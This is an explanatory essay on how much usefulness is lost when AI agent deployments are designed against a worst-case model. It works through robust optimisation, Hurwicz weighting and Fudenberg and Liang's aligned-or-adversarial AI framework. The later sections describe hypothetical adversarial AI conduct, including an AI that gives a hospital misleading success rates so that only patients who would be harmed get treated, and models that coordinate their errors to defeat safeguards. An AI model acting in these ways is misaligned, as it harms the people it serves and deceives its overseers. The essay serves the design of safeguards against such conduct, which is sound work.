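# How much usefulness is lost by designing AI agent deployments against a worst-case model

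## What does it mean to design a deployment against a worst-case model?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, carries it out using tools such as a web browser, and acts with little supervision. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), people have less control over what an agent does, so unreliable behaviour can become a major problem.

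A deployment design sets what an agent may read, what it may change, how much it may spend, and which of its actions a person or another program checks first. The usefulness of a design is the value of the work the agent delivers under it, minus the losses from checks and delays. For example, an agent that writes good code but waits two days for every approval is less useful than the same agent without the wait.

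The organisation has to settle the design without knowing exactly what sort of model it has. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that differ from its designer's. In the extreme case it is adversarial, meaning that it seeks the designer's loss. How often either will occur is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats misalignment as one factor that makes loss of control more likely, where loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. It reports that experts disagree about how likely and how severe such an event would be. Less dramatic incidents with agents have already occurred, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes them to immature safety practices and to trade-offs between capability and security.

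One response is to design as if the model were trying to do harm. Some companies already do this in part. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) sets out a rule of "least privilege", under which no agent's access may exceed its role and purpose. The company also wants everything an agent does monitored, and it does not run agents it cannot monitor. It therefore loses all the work those agents would have done, including the work of any that would have behaved well.

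### The maximin choice

Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, has a standard way of writing this kind of caution down. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), describe its model of uncertainty as "deterministic and set-based". The decision maker lists what might happen and attaches no probabilities to the list. For a deployment, the list is the threat set M, the set of possible model behaviours that the design must withstand. (In robust optimisation the usual name is the uncertainty set.) Write V(d, m) for the usefulness of design d when the model turns out to be m, counting any damage as negative. The robust problem is then:

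choose d to maximise the minimum of V(d, m) over all m in M.

For each design, the inner step finds the worst-case model, which is the member of the threat set that does the most harm under that design. The outer step then picks the design whose worst outcome is best, a rule called maximin.

In an invented example, a company wants an agent to maintain its billing software and is considering three designs. Under open access, the agent edits the live system without review. Under gated access, a person approves each change before it takes effect. Under sealed access, the agent works on a copy with no network connection, and the company uses only results that an automatic test can confirm. The threat set contains three models: an aligned one, a careless one that shares the company's aims but makes mistakes, and an adversarial one. Payoffs are in arbitrary units, with zero for not deploying the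 agent.

| Design | Aligned model | Careless model | Adversarial model | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 | 40 | −900 | −900 |
| Gated access | 80 | 70 | −20 | −20 |
| Sealed access | 30 | 28 | 20 | 20 |

Under maximin, the company chooses sealed access, because 20 is the highest payoff in the last column. The payoff is positive even with an adversarial model because of an assumption that the company would notice at once if the agent handed in nothing, so the model has to deliver some work that passes the test. If that assumption were a little too generous and the true payoff were 5, the company would still choose sealed access. If the payoff were below zero, the same rule would favor leaving the agent switched off.

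What does the company pay for its guarantee? Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, give a plain definition of the price of robustness, an idea they credit to Bertsimas and Sim: the performance that a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario. The nominal case is the one the designer expects or hopes for, here an aligned model. So the company compares the best design for an aligned model with the design it has actually chosen, and values both under the aligned model:

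price of robustness = V(best design for the aligned model, aligned) − V(robust design, aligned) = 100 − 30 = 70.

This design loses 70 of the 100 available units if the model is well behaved, but it raises the worst outcome from −900 to 20.

Gated access provides most of that improvement with a much smaller loss of usefulness. It raises the worst outcome to −20 and gives up 20 units in the aligned case. Gaining the last 40 units of protection means losing another 50 units in the aligned case. A designer following maximin makes that trade however unlikely the adversarial model is, because the formula contains no probabilities. Knowing some probabilities, or comparing the designs by their regrets, would give the designer more basis for choosing.

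"Optimising for the worst case" can also mislead about the order of events, because the company commits to a design before it finds out which model it has. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) calls the phrase too vague and shows why with a small problem. The aim is to maximise y₁ + y₂ subject to a₁y₁ ≤ 1 and a₂y₂ ≤ 1, where the pair (a₁, a₂) can lie anywhere on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Someone who must fix y₁ and y₂ in advance has to allow for both a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, even though no single pair has both values at 1, so each quantity can be at most 1 and the best total is 2. Someone who could see the pair before choosing would get 2√2, about 2.83, even from the least favourable pair.

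Deployments can have the same structure. Suppose a model has a limited capacity for mischief and could spend it on either of two permissions. A design fixed in advance has to restrict each permission as though the model's whole effort went there, although no model could attack both at full strength. The worst-case model for one design may then be a different model from the worst case for another. (In the billing example the adversarial model happens to be the worst for all three designs, which keeps things simple.)

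### Weighing the best outcome against the worst

Maximin looks at one number per design. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to look at two. Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, describes the setting Hurwicz had in mind, in which evidence is so sparse that the decision maker cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. The rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Pettigrew states the weight as a weight on the best outcome. For questions of caution it is handier to put it on the worst. The Hurwicz weight η, a number from 0 to 1, then gives

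score of d = η × (worst outcome of d) + (1 − η) × (best outcome of d).

At η = 1 this is maximin, and at η = 0 it is pure optimism. For the three designs the scores are:

- open access: 100 − 1000η
- gated access: 80 − 100η
- sealed access: 30 − 10η

Open access is best only when η, the weight the designer puts on the worst outcome, is below 1/45 (about 0.02). Gated access is best from there up to 5/9 (about 0.56), and sealed access is best above that. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses this kind of linear weighting for a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned.

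The careless model's payoff under gated access could be anything between −20 and 80 without changing the score. This is partly a consequence of taking ignorance seriously, although it looks like a defect. In Pettigrew's reconstruction of Hurwicz's argument, four mild-looking conditions on preferences are enough to make every outcome except the best and worst irrelevant. The important condition is that merging two states of the world should not affect a choice between options that treat those states alike. So it should not matter whether the company lists one careless model or splits it into ten varieties with identical payoffs. If the number of entries on the list carries no information, there is no obvious basis for giving the middle entries any particular weight.

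Pettigrew himself now thinks the focus on two outcomes is too restrictive, and he notes that the conditions are very close to contradictory. If an engineer improves the gated design so that a careless model yields 75 instead of 70, and nothing else changes, the company should surely prefer the improved version, but the Hurwicz rule ranks the two equally. Adding the requirement that the rule rank the improved version higher makes the conditions inconsistent. This seems a good reason to treat η as a rough expression of temperament and not to use it for fine comparisons.

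### Reasons for assuming the worst

People often have different reasons for arguing for worst-case design. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, separates several of them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. The most direct is that something may be optimising against the designer. If ten clever people search an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Even if harmful actions are a tiny share of all possible actions, their rarity offers no reassurance, because the model is looking for exactly those. Blocking only some of its routes to them achieves little.

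Shlegeris limits this argument to what an adversarial model does. It does not apply to whether training produces an adversarial model, because the training procedure is not itself adversarial. If half of the models that training might produce were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. The frequency of bad models therefore matters at that step, not just whether any exist. Shlegeris says he confused the two cases until shortly before he wrote the post.

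The figure of −900 in the payoff table is already based on the assumption that an adversarial model with open access has searched for the most damaging thing it can do. The argument from optimisation supports that figure. Maximin then takes a second minimum, across the columns, as though an opponent also chose which model the company received. Someone who tampered with the model might be such an opponent, but ordinary training is not, so a company needs some further reason to apply maximin across model types.

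A second argument in Shlegeris's list is generality. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe this is usually true, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers lose little by starting with a pessimistic assumption, and they can drop it later if the problem proves impossible. A company that runs an agent under such an assumption, however, loses usefulness every day the agent works. Generality is a good reason to adopt a general solution that is nearly as useful as a specialised one, but a much weaker reason if the general solution provides 30 units of usefulness and the specialised one provides 100.

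The third argument is about where to direct effort. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely may still work on the worlds where it is a close call, because extra work changes the odds most there. Shlegeris models the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 per cent. This can justify a research team spending a year on hostile models it doesn't expect to encounter, but it gives the billing company no reason to seal off its agent. The difference matches a distinction Shlegeris credits to Mary Phuong, between when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate on the cases where they do.

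A worst-case design can also be justified without believing that the model is hostile. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a person whose adviser is truthful with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. They judge each way of using the advice by its guaranteed expected payoff, which mathematically means treating the misaligned adviser as an enemy. But they stress that the criterion reflects an "inability to rule out any output of the misaligned AI", not a fear that the AI is actively adversarial. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), similarly argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He therefore wants companies to handle models as they handle powerful insiders, with limited privileges, logs and containment boundaries.

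This lets a designer defend a cautious design with weaker assumptions, but the loss of usefulness stays at 70 whatever the company's motives for sealing the agent off. Dworczak and Smolin assign a probability to whether the adviser is aligned and apply the worst case only to how a misaligned adviser behaves, an approach they trace to Hurwicz. Shlegeris's distinction leads to a similar approach.

### Worst among which models?

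The maximin choice depends heavily on which models are in the threat set. With only the aligned model in it, the company chooses open access and loses no usefulness. Adding the careless model changes the worst outcomes to 40, 70 and 28, so the company chooses gated access and loses 20. Adding the adversarial model changes the choice to sealed access and raises the loss to 70. Maximin would then still pick sealed access even if the company removed the other two models from the set.

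The set can also grow until no deployment is acceptable. If it included a model able to break out of the sealed environment and damage the live system, sealed access would lose its guarantee of 20 as well, and the company might find that it could avoid an intolerable worst outcome only by having no agent. "Worst case" therefore has no meaning until someone has said which cases count. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) makes this explicit for a related method, whose sets contain probability distributions, by showing that choosing the set means choosing the measure of robustness. It also tries to address familiar concerns about worst-case models, including the lack of any systematic way to choose the set's type or size.

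Designing against a worst-case model does not necessarily sacrifice much usefulness. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis find that robust solutions "need not be overly conservative" and are often very similar to solutions that use probabilities. The billing example loses so much usefulness because one model in its set is far more destructive than the rest, and the only design that guarantees a positive payoff with that model also restricts the aligned model.

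Leaving a model out reduces the usefulness lost, but it also limits what the company can claim. Gorissen and colleagues list as one of the basic assumptions of robust optimisation that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the facts fall inside the chosen set. Outside it there is no guarantee, and the damage from a wrong omission can be moderate or ruinous. A company that left out the adversarial model, chose gated access and then met one would lose 20 units. If it had left out the careless model too, it would have chosen open access and lost 900 units to the same adversarial model. The payoff table doesn't show what evidence could justify either omission.

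## How is the price of robustness measured, and how large is it in standard problems?

The billing company's loss of 70 of its 100 units is an invented example. Operations researchers have calculated the price of robustness for many ordinary planning problems, and it is often a few per cent or less. It is this low in large part because the calculations assume that errors partly cancel out, so whether it would be similarly low for AI deployments depends on whether that assumption holds for them.

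Most of the test problems are linear programs. A linear program chooses the amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of various activities so as to maximise a total value, subject to limits of the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

Here aⱼ is the amount of some resource that one unit of activity j uses, and b is the amount available. For a freight company loading a plane, aⱼ would be the weight of crate j, b the weight limit, and xⱼ would equal 1 if the crate goes on board and 0 if it doesn't. Restricting xⱼ to whole numbers makes this an integer program, but the same methods of protection apply. The company knows only that each weight lies within âⱼ of its nominal value, so a crate listed at 25 kilos with âⱼ = 2.5 weighs between 22.5 and 27.5 kilos.

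The planner measures the price of robustness by solving the problem twice, first with the nominal coefficients and then with the requirement that the limit hold for every combination of coefficients in the uncertainty set. The price is the gap between the two optimal values, usually given as a percentage of the nominal optimum, and it depends on which combinations the planner includes in the set.

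### From intervals to ellipsoids

The oldest answer admits every combination. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, let each activity's resource use be anything in a given set and accepted a plan only if the total stayed within the available resources whatever happened. When each coefficient has its own interval, the protected limit is

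Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The first sum is the nominal use of the resource. The second is a safety margin, large enough to cover every coefficient taking its worst value at once. The freight company would load the plane as though every crate were as heavy as it could be.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this "extremely conservative" because coefficients generally cannot all take their worst values together. They still see a place for worst-case thinking because some limits are hard. Their example is a chemical plant that breaks raw materials into components and recombines them. The plant cannot use more of a component than the first stage produced, even if the shortfall was unlikely.

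Their alternative is to let the coefficients range over an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that leaves out the corners where everything goes wrong at once. In its simplest form the protected limit becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ âⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b,

where Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of breaking the limit is at most exp(−Ω²/2). Suppose a plan has 100 activities, each of which might use up to 1 unit more or less than expected. Soyster's margin is 100 units. The square root in the ellipsoidal margin is only 10, so a planner content with a 1 per cent chance of failure needs Ω of about 3.03 and a margin of about 30.

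Independent errors partly offset each other. For this reason, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, recommend the method only where there are strong grounds for believing that the errors are random and that extreme values are very rare.

### What the nominal case is worth

The same survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski includes an antenna design problem in which the price of robustness looks very high. An engineer has to combine the signals of 40 concentric antenna rings so that reception is nearly uniform in one band of directions and as weak as possible in most other directions. The best nominal design lets through a signal of at most 0.018 in the unwanted directions. The ellipsoidal design lets through 0.065, and the interval design, which is Soyster's kind, lets through 0.110, so by the usual measure full protection makes the antenna about six times worse.

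But the sixfold loss is measured against a nominal antenna that nobody could build, because it requires a precision no manufacturer has. In simulations of 100 copies with the ring weights off by at most 0.1 per cent, the unwanted signal was between 97 and 536. The performance of the two robust designs hardly changed, even with errors of 2 per cent.

In another of their examples, protection reduces performance very little. A truss of thin elastic bars, designed for a single load, deformed more than 3,360 times as much under the worst load in the uncertainty set as under that load. A robust version kept that ratio to 1.003 and was only 0.2 per cent less rigid under the original load.

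Ben-Tal and Nemirovski ran a broader test on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of such problems. They first randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the ordinary optimal solution violated some constraint by more than half of the constraint's right-hand side. They next computed solutions protected against errors of 0.1 per cent and never lost more than 1 per cent of the objective. Interval and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets gave similar results. In their earlier account of the study, *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), they found it surprising that the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

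An optimal solution often sits at the limit of its constraints, where a small error can make it fail but a slightly more conservative choice can prevent the failure. An AI deployment may be different. If the model is aligned, the billing company's open design would deliver its full value, and sealing the agent off would lose some of it.

### A budget for things going wrong

Ellipsoids have a practical drawback. They turn a linear problem into a nonlinear one, which is more work to solve and especially awkward when the decisions are whole numbers. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, kept Soyster's intervals and instead limited how many coefficients can move. Their protected limit is

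Σ aⱼxⱼ + max over S of (Σ over j in S of âⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b,

where S can be any set of at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients.

The first sum is again the nominal use. In the second term, âⱼ|xⱼ| is the extra resource that activity j would consume if its coefficient went all the way to its worst value. S is the set of coefficients that go wrong, and taking the maximum means that the planner leaves room for the most damaging such set. The number Γ is the budget of uncertainty. At Γ = 0 there is no protection, and at Γ = n the formula is Soyster's. With Γ = 3, the freight company reserves enough capacity for the three crates on board with the largest possible errors, whichever crates those are. (Γ need not be whole. At 3.5, a fourth crate can be wrong by half its range.)

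Linear programming duality lets the planner find the maximum without checking every set S, of which there may be an enormous number. The maximum equals the smallest value of Γz + Σ pⱼ for which z and every pⱼ are at least zero and z + pⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ| for every uncertain j. Here z can be read as the protection needed per unit of the budget Γ, and pⱼ as the extra protection needed for an activity whose possible error exceeds z. The original problem stays linear when these variables are added. They also give a marginal price of robustness. Except in degenerate cases, raising Γ slightly lowers the optimal value at a rate of z times q, where q is the value of one more unit of the scarce resource.

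The budget provides two guarantees. If no more than Γ coefficients move, and each stays in its interval, the limit holds with certainty. If more than Γ move, the limit still holds with high probability, provided that the errors are independent and symmetric. Bertsimas and Sim's simplest bound on the chance of failure is

exp(−Γ²/2n).

The proof relies on the errors being independent and symmetric. Let ηⱼ be the error in coefficient j as a fraction of its maximum, so ηⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The limit can fail only if a weighted sum of these errors, with no weight above 1, reaches Γ. For any positive θ, Markov's inequality bounds the chance of that by the expected value of exp(θ × the weighted sum), divided by exp(θΓ). Because the errors are independent, this expected value is a product of n separate expectations, one for each error. Symmetry removes the odd powers of θ from each one, so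 each is at most exp(θ²/2). The chance of failure is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), which is smallest when θ = Γ/n.

Since Γ appears squared and n does not, the budget needed for a fixed level of safety grows only with the square root of n. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a tighter bound, and they calculate the budget that keeps the chance of failure below 1 per cent:

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the tighter bound | Tighter Γ as a share of n |
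|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With 2,000 sources of error, the planner prepares for about one in twenty going wrong, but with only five, the planner has to prepare for all of them, so the plan is as conservative as one made with Soyster's method.

### Three experiments with the budget

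Bertsimas and Sim's first experiment is a loading problem like the freight company's. It has 200 items, with nominal weights from 20 to 29 and values from 16 to 77, and a capacity of 4,000. Each weight may be off by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

| Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value of the load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no protection | 5,592 | none |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
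| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 70.7 | 0.00004% | 5,432 | 2.86% |
| full protection | cannot happen | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Even full protection costs less than one might expect. Treating every item as 10 per cent heavier is the same as cutting the capacity by a eleventh, or about 9 per cent, but the planner leaves behind the items that are worth least for their weight, so the value falls by only 5.5 per cent. The budget then removes most of that loss. Each further item in the budget costs about two units of value, a nearly constant amount, while the bound on the chance of overloading falls faster and faster. (The 0.57 per cent comes from the tighter bound. The simple formula gives about 3.4 per cent at the same Γ.)

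The second experiment uses a portfolio of up to 150 stocks in which stocks with higher expected returns are also riskier. Bertsimas and Sim simulated 10,000 outcomes for each budget. A return of 1.200 means one unit of money becomes 1.2.

| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Highest simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 1.489 |
| 20 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 |
| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.174 |

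With no protection, the investor puts everything into the stock with the highest expected return and can lose almost 9 per cent of the money. At Γ = 20, the investor holds all 150 stocks, gives up 3.2 percentage points of expected return and gains at least 12.5 per cent in every simulation. Increasing Γ to 45 looks not worthwhile, because the investor gives up another 1.8 points and the lowest simulated return rises by only 0.2 points. Somewhere above Γ = 40, the solution switches abruptly from the broad portfolio to the single stock with the best worst-case return, and the standard deviation rises from 0.013 to 0.024.

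The third experiment, on the NETLIB problem PILOT4, gave less encouraging results. The problem has 1,000 variables and 411 rows, and Bertsimas and Sim let the coefficients that looked too precise to be exact vary by up to 2 per cent. Full protection worsens the optimal value by 7.11 per cent. Accepting a chance of failure of about 2.3 per cent reduces that loss only to 6.90 per cent, and accepting 16 per cent reduces it to 6.51 per cent. Even with a bound of one half on the chance of failure, which is hardly a guarantee, the loss is 3.68 per cent. The loss stays high because no constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and some have just one, so there are too few errors to average out.

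PILOT4 was also among the 90 problems in which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski never lost more than 1 per cent, but they were protecting against errors of 0.1 per cent, a twentieth of the size. So a reported price of robustness means little unless we also know how large the errors are and how many of them are independent.

The measured price of robustness also depends on whether the probabilities used in the comparison are right. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* compares three robust portfolio methods with an exact method that minimises the probability of loss for a given expected return. On the original data, ten assets and 300 months of returns, the exact method did best, though it reduced the probability of loss by at most 2 or 3 per cent. The budget method, one of the three robust methods, looked conservative. When the returns were randomly changed by up to 2 per cent, one of the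 robust methods always beat the exact one, and the budget portfolios hardly changed. Part of the apparent price of robustness on the original data therefore came from allowing for errors in that data.

Protecting against the worst case can still be impossible, even when every possible case has a solution. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example. Two quantities x₁ and x₂ must be non-negative, add up to 1, and satisfy both a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1. The planner knows that a₁ and a₂ add up to 2 and that each lies between ½ and 1½. At least one of them is therefore 1 or more, and a planner who knew which one could meet both conditions by setting the matching x to 1 and the other to 0. A planner who must choose x₁ and x₂ before learning a₁ and a₂ has to satisfy the first condition at a₁ = ½, which forces x₁ to be 0, and the second at a₂ = ½, which forces x₂ to be 0. They cannot both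 be 0 because they must add up to 1, so no plan works for all possible values of a₁ and a₂.

### Errors that do not cancel

An organisation planning an AI deployment may not be able to get a guarantee for a loss as small as the 1.54 per cent in the loading problem, partly because the errors can be much larger. Each item's weight in that problem is off by at most a tenth. In the billing example, replacing an aligned model with an adversarial one under open access changes the payoff by 1,000 units, ten times the value of the work.

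The other obstacle is that the proof of the bound assumes independent errors that are as likely to help as to hurt, so that items heavier than their labels tend to be offset by lighter ones. An adversarial model has no reason to make helpful errors, and it can make the harmful ones coincide. If such a model filled in the weights, it could make every item in the 1.54 per cent load 10 per cent heavier than its label. The plane would then certainly be overloaded, and the 0.57 per cent figure would not apply.

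A model does not have to be hostile for the bound to fail. Copies of one model share the same training and the same learned parameters, so a mistake that one copy makes is likely to turn up in the others. Bertsimas and Sim have a version of their method for errors with shared causes. Their example is a set of asset returns predicted from a regression, where a few underlying factors move everything. Each coefficient is now

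aⱼ + η₁g₁ⱼ + η₂g₂ⱼ + … ,

where each η, between −1 and 1, is the state of one common source, and gₖⱼ is the effect of source k on coefficient j. The sources are independent of each other and symmetric. The budget Γ now limits the number of sources that go wrong, and n in the probability bound becomes the number of sources. The number of coefficients drops out.

Suppose there is only one source, and that it can push every coefficient to the top of its interval. Then full protection means Γ = 1, and the protected limit is

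Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ gⱼxⱼ ≤ b,

with every gⱼ equal to âⱼ and no xⱼ negative. This is Soyster's formula again. In the loading problem, the price goes back up to 5.5 per cent. A planner who reserves any less can say very little about the chance of failure, because a symmetric source may be at its bad extreme half of the time. The tighter bound gives exactly one half for a single source at Γ = 1, and the simple one gives 0.61. (At Γ = 1 the limit in fact always holds, but the certainty comes from covering the whole interval and owes nothing to the probabilities.)

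By calculation from the published figures, the load that gave up 1.54 per cent has a margin of at most about 107 units, enough to cover errors of up to 2.9 units in each of 36.8 items. A faulty scale that under-reported every weight by the full 10 per cent would make the load about 390 units heavier than planned. If the scale's error were equally likely to be anything from 10 per cent too low to 10 per cent too high, the plane would be overloaded more than a third of the time.

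In the portfolio problem, if all 150 stocks had their worst year together, the broad portfolio at Γ = 20 would return about 1.014, far below its simulated low of 1.125. The single low-risk stock held at Γ = 45 would still return 1.127. The extra protection, which looked wasteful when returns were independent, would therefore raise the return by 11 percentage points.

Suppose a company runs 100 purchasing agents, each of which might overspend or underspend its monthly allowance by up to 1 unit. If the errors were independent and symmetric, a reserve of 24.3 units would keep the chance of a shortfall below 1 per cent. If all 100 agents are copies of one model that tends to misjudge prices, the company may need the full 100. Even with five models from different developers, 20 copies of each and complete independence between the models, the company would need the full reserve to get the risk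 below 1 per cent, as the first row of the table of budgets implies.

Real copies would probably fall between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and do not share every mistake. The number of independent sources that 100 copies amount to has to be measured.

The deterministic guarantee still holds. If at most Γ things go wrong, each by no more than its allowed amount, the limit holds whether chance, a shared flaw or an adversary picked them, because the maximum in the protected limit already allows for the worst choice. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* notes that set-based protection may be the only reasonable option when the uncertainty is not random, and a scheming model is a clear case of that.

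If the purchasing company had spending controls that stopped more than ten agents from overspending in the same month, a reserve of 10 units would be enough even against a hostile model. The controls would have to be ones the model could not get around, because Γ is now the maximum number of agents the system lets overspend, rather than an estimate of how many will do so by chance. The controls would also have to enforce the allowance of 1 unit per agent. If a single agent could empty the company's account, even a budget of Γ = 1 would include the loss of everything in it.

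## What does caution cost when the AI is either fully aligned or fully adverse?

The purchasing company's spending controls limited how many agents could go wrong at once and how much each could lose. Fudenberg and Liang apply a similar limit in the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, where a single AI is either perfectly aligned or perfectly adversarial. Their example is a hospital deciding which patients should receive a risky treatment, but the decision could equally be whether to pay an invoice or merge a change into a program. In the simplest version of the model, the most an aligned AI can add equals the most an adversarial one can take away.

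### Choosing whom to treat

Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital sorts its patients into groups, for example by age. From past data, it knows the share p of patients in each group for whom the treatment works. It does not know which patients these are, but the AI may be able to tell from further information such as scans, genetic markers or clinical notes.

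The hospital fixes the treatment rate r, the fraction of the group that gets the treatment, and the AI picks the patients. Fudenberg and Liang choose this safeguard because a hospital can easily count treatments even when it cannot check the reasoning behind each one.

The hospital is unsure about the AI's aims and about how much the extra information reveals. Economists call whatever settles the second kind of uncertainty "Nature". In the best case the AI and Nature both favour the hospital, and in the worst case both work against it.

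If the hospital distrusts the AI, it makes the same decision for everyone in the group. Treating nobody is worth 0 and treating everybody is worth p − (1 − p), so the better of the two gives

d(p) = max(0, 2p − 1).

The AI has no influence here, so the best and worst payoffs are the same. This is the distrust point.

At the reliance point the hospital sets r = p, which allows exactly as many treatments as there are patients who would benefit. An aligned AI picks those patients, and the payoff is b(p) = p. An adversarial AI picks patients for whom the treatment fails. If p is at most ½ there are enough of them to fill every place, and the payoff is w(p) = −p. If p is above ½ the AI runs out of them after 1 − p treatments, and the remaining 2p − 1 have to go to patients who benefit. The payoff is then (2p − 1) − (1 − p), or

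w(p) = 3p − 2.

| Share who benefit (p) | Distrust | Reliance, aligned AI | Reliance, adversarial AI | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The gain equals the loss in every row because the AI is in effect making exceptions to a default, and each exception gains or loses 1. At p = 0.4, the default is to treat nobody, and the AI makes exceptions for 40 of every 100 patients. At p = 0.7, the default is to treat everybody, and the AI exempts 30. Exempting a patient whom the treatment would have harmed gains 1, and exempting one whom it would have helped loses 1.

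Fudenberg and Liang define the risk-reward frontier as the set of best-case and worst-case payoff pairs that no other design improves on. Here it is a straight line of slope −1 from the distrust point to the reliance point. A hospital that puts the Hurwicz weight η on the worst case prefers reliance when (1 − η) × gain is larger than η × loss. If gains and losses are equal, it prefers reliance when η is below ½. At ½ it switches from full reliance to none in every group at once. A treatment rate between the two extremes only reduces the possible gain and loss together, so Fudenberg and Liang warn against depending on rate limits alone.

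Robustness can therefore lose a lot of usefulness. If the AI is aligned, a hospital that distrusts it gives up all of the 0.4 available at p = 0.4, and 0.3 of the 0.7 available at p = 0.7. At p = 0.1 it also gives up everything available, but that is only 0.1. The absolute loss is largest when the treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half.

Fixing the treatment rate is still worthwhile, because otherwise an adversarial AI at p = 0.4 could treat all 60 patients in 100 whom the treatment would harm. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang show how it could do this without detection. The AI reports success rates, and the hospital chooses whom to treat based on its report. Suppose the 40 per cent of patients who would benefit are exactly those with some attribute. The AI reports that the treatment works for none of them and for two-thirds of the other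 60 per cent. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the overall success rate the hospital already knows. The hospital then treats everyone who would be harmed and no one who would benefit, for a payoff of −0.6.

The switch at ½ also depends on a wrong treatment doing as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm were nine times the benefit, as it is for open access in the billing example, the hospital at p = 0.4 would rely on an unrestricted AI only for η below 0.1.

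### Limiting what the AI can learn

The hospital can improve on the one-for-one exchange by controlling what the AI reads. Suppose it supplies only inputs that can never put a patient's chance of success below L or above U. Since the average for the group has to be p, the largest share of patients who can have the chance U is

r* = (p − L) / (U − L),

and the hospital uses this as its treatment rate.

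Take p = 0.4 with L = 0.2 and U = 1. The treatment rate is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In the best case all 25 treated patients in 100 benefit, which gives 0.25. In the worst case the AI fills the places with patients whose chance is 0.2, so 5 benefit and 20 suffer harm, which gives −0.15. (The other 75 patients then include 35 who would have benefited, a rate of 47 per cent, so this case respects the limits.)

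Under Fudenberg and Liang's Theorem 1, the slope of a group's frontier is the gain divided by the loss. Here it is 0.25/(−0.15), or −5/3, so reliance is worthwhile as long as η/(1 − η) is at most 5/3, which means η is at most 0.625. Scoring the design directly gives the same threshold, since 0.25(1 − η) − 0.15η reaches zero at η = 0.625. Compared with unrestricted inputs, the limits reduce the possible gain by 0.15 and the possible loss by 0.25.

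Only one of the two limits has any effect in this example, and that is the best arrangement. When p is below ½, the hospital should never restrict evidence that a patient will benefit, because an aligned AI needs it to find the right patients and an adversarial AI is looking for patients who will not benefit. Evidence that the treatment will certainly fail is more dangerous, because it lets an adversarial AI fill its quota with patients it is sure to harm. An aligned AI can manage without much of this evidence, since the patients it does not pick go untreated anyway.

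Above ½, the advice reverses. The hospital treats by default, and the AI's job is to find patients who should not be treated. The hospital should then allow conclusive evidence of harm but restrict conclusive evidence of benefit, because an adversarial AI could use the latter to withhold treatment from patients certain to need it.

How tight should the limit be? With U = 1, the gain is r* and the loss is r*(1 − 2L). Raising L makes each treated patient less of a risk, but it also reduces the number of patients the AI can pick out. Fudenberg and Liang find that the best lower limit for a group with p below ½ is

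L = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

for η between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). Below that range the hospital imposes no limit, and above it the hospital does without the AI. Applying the formula to p = 0.4 gives these results:

| Weight on the worst case (η) | Best lower limit (L) | Gain if aligned | Loss if adversarial | Share of the aligned benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | none | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0% |
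| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.124 | 44% |
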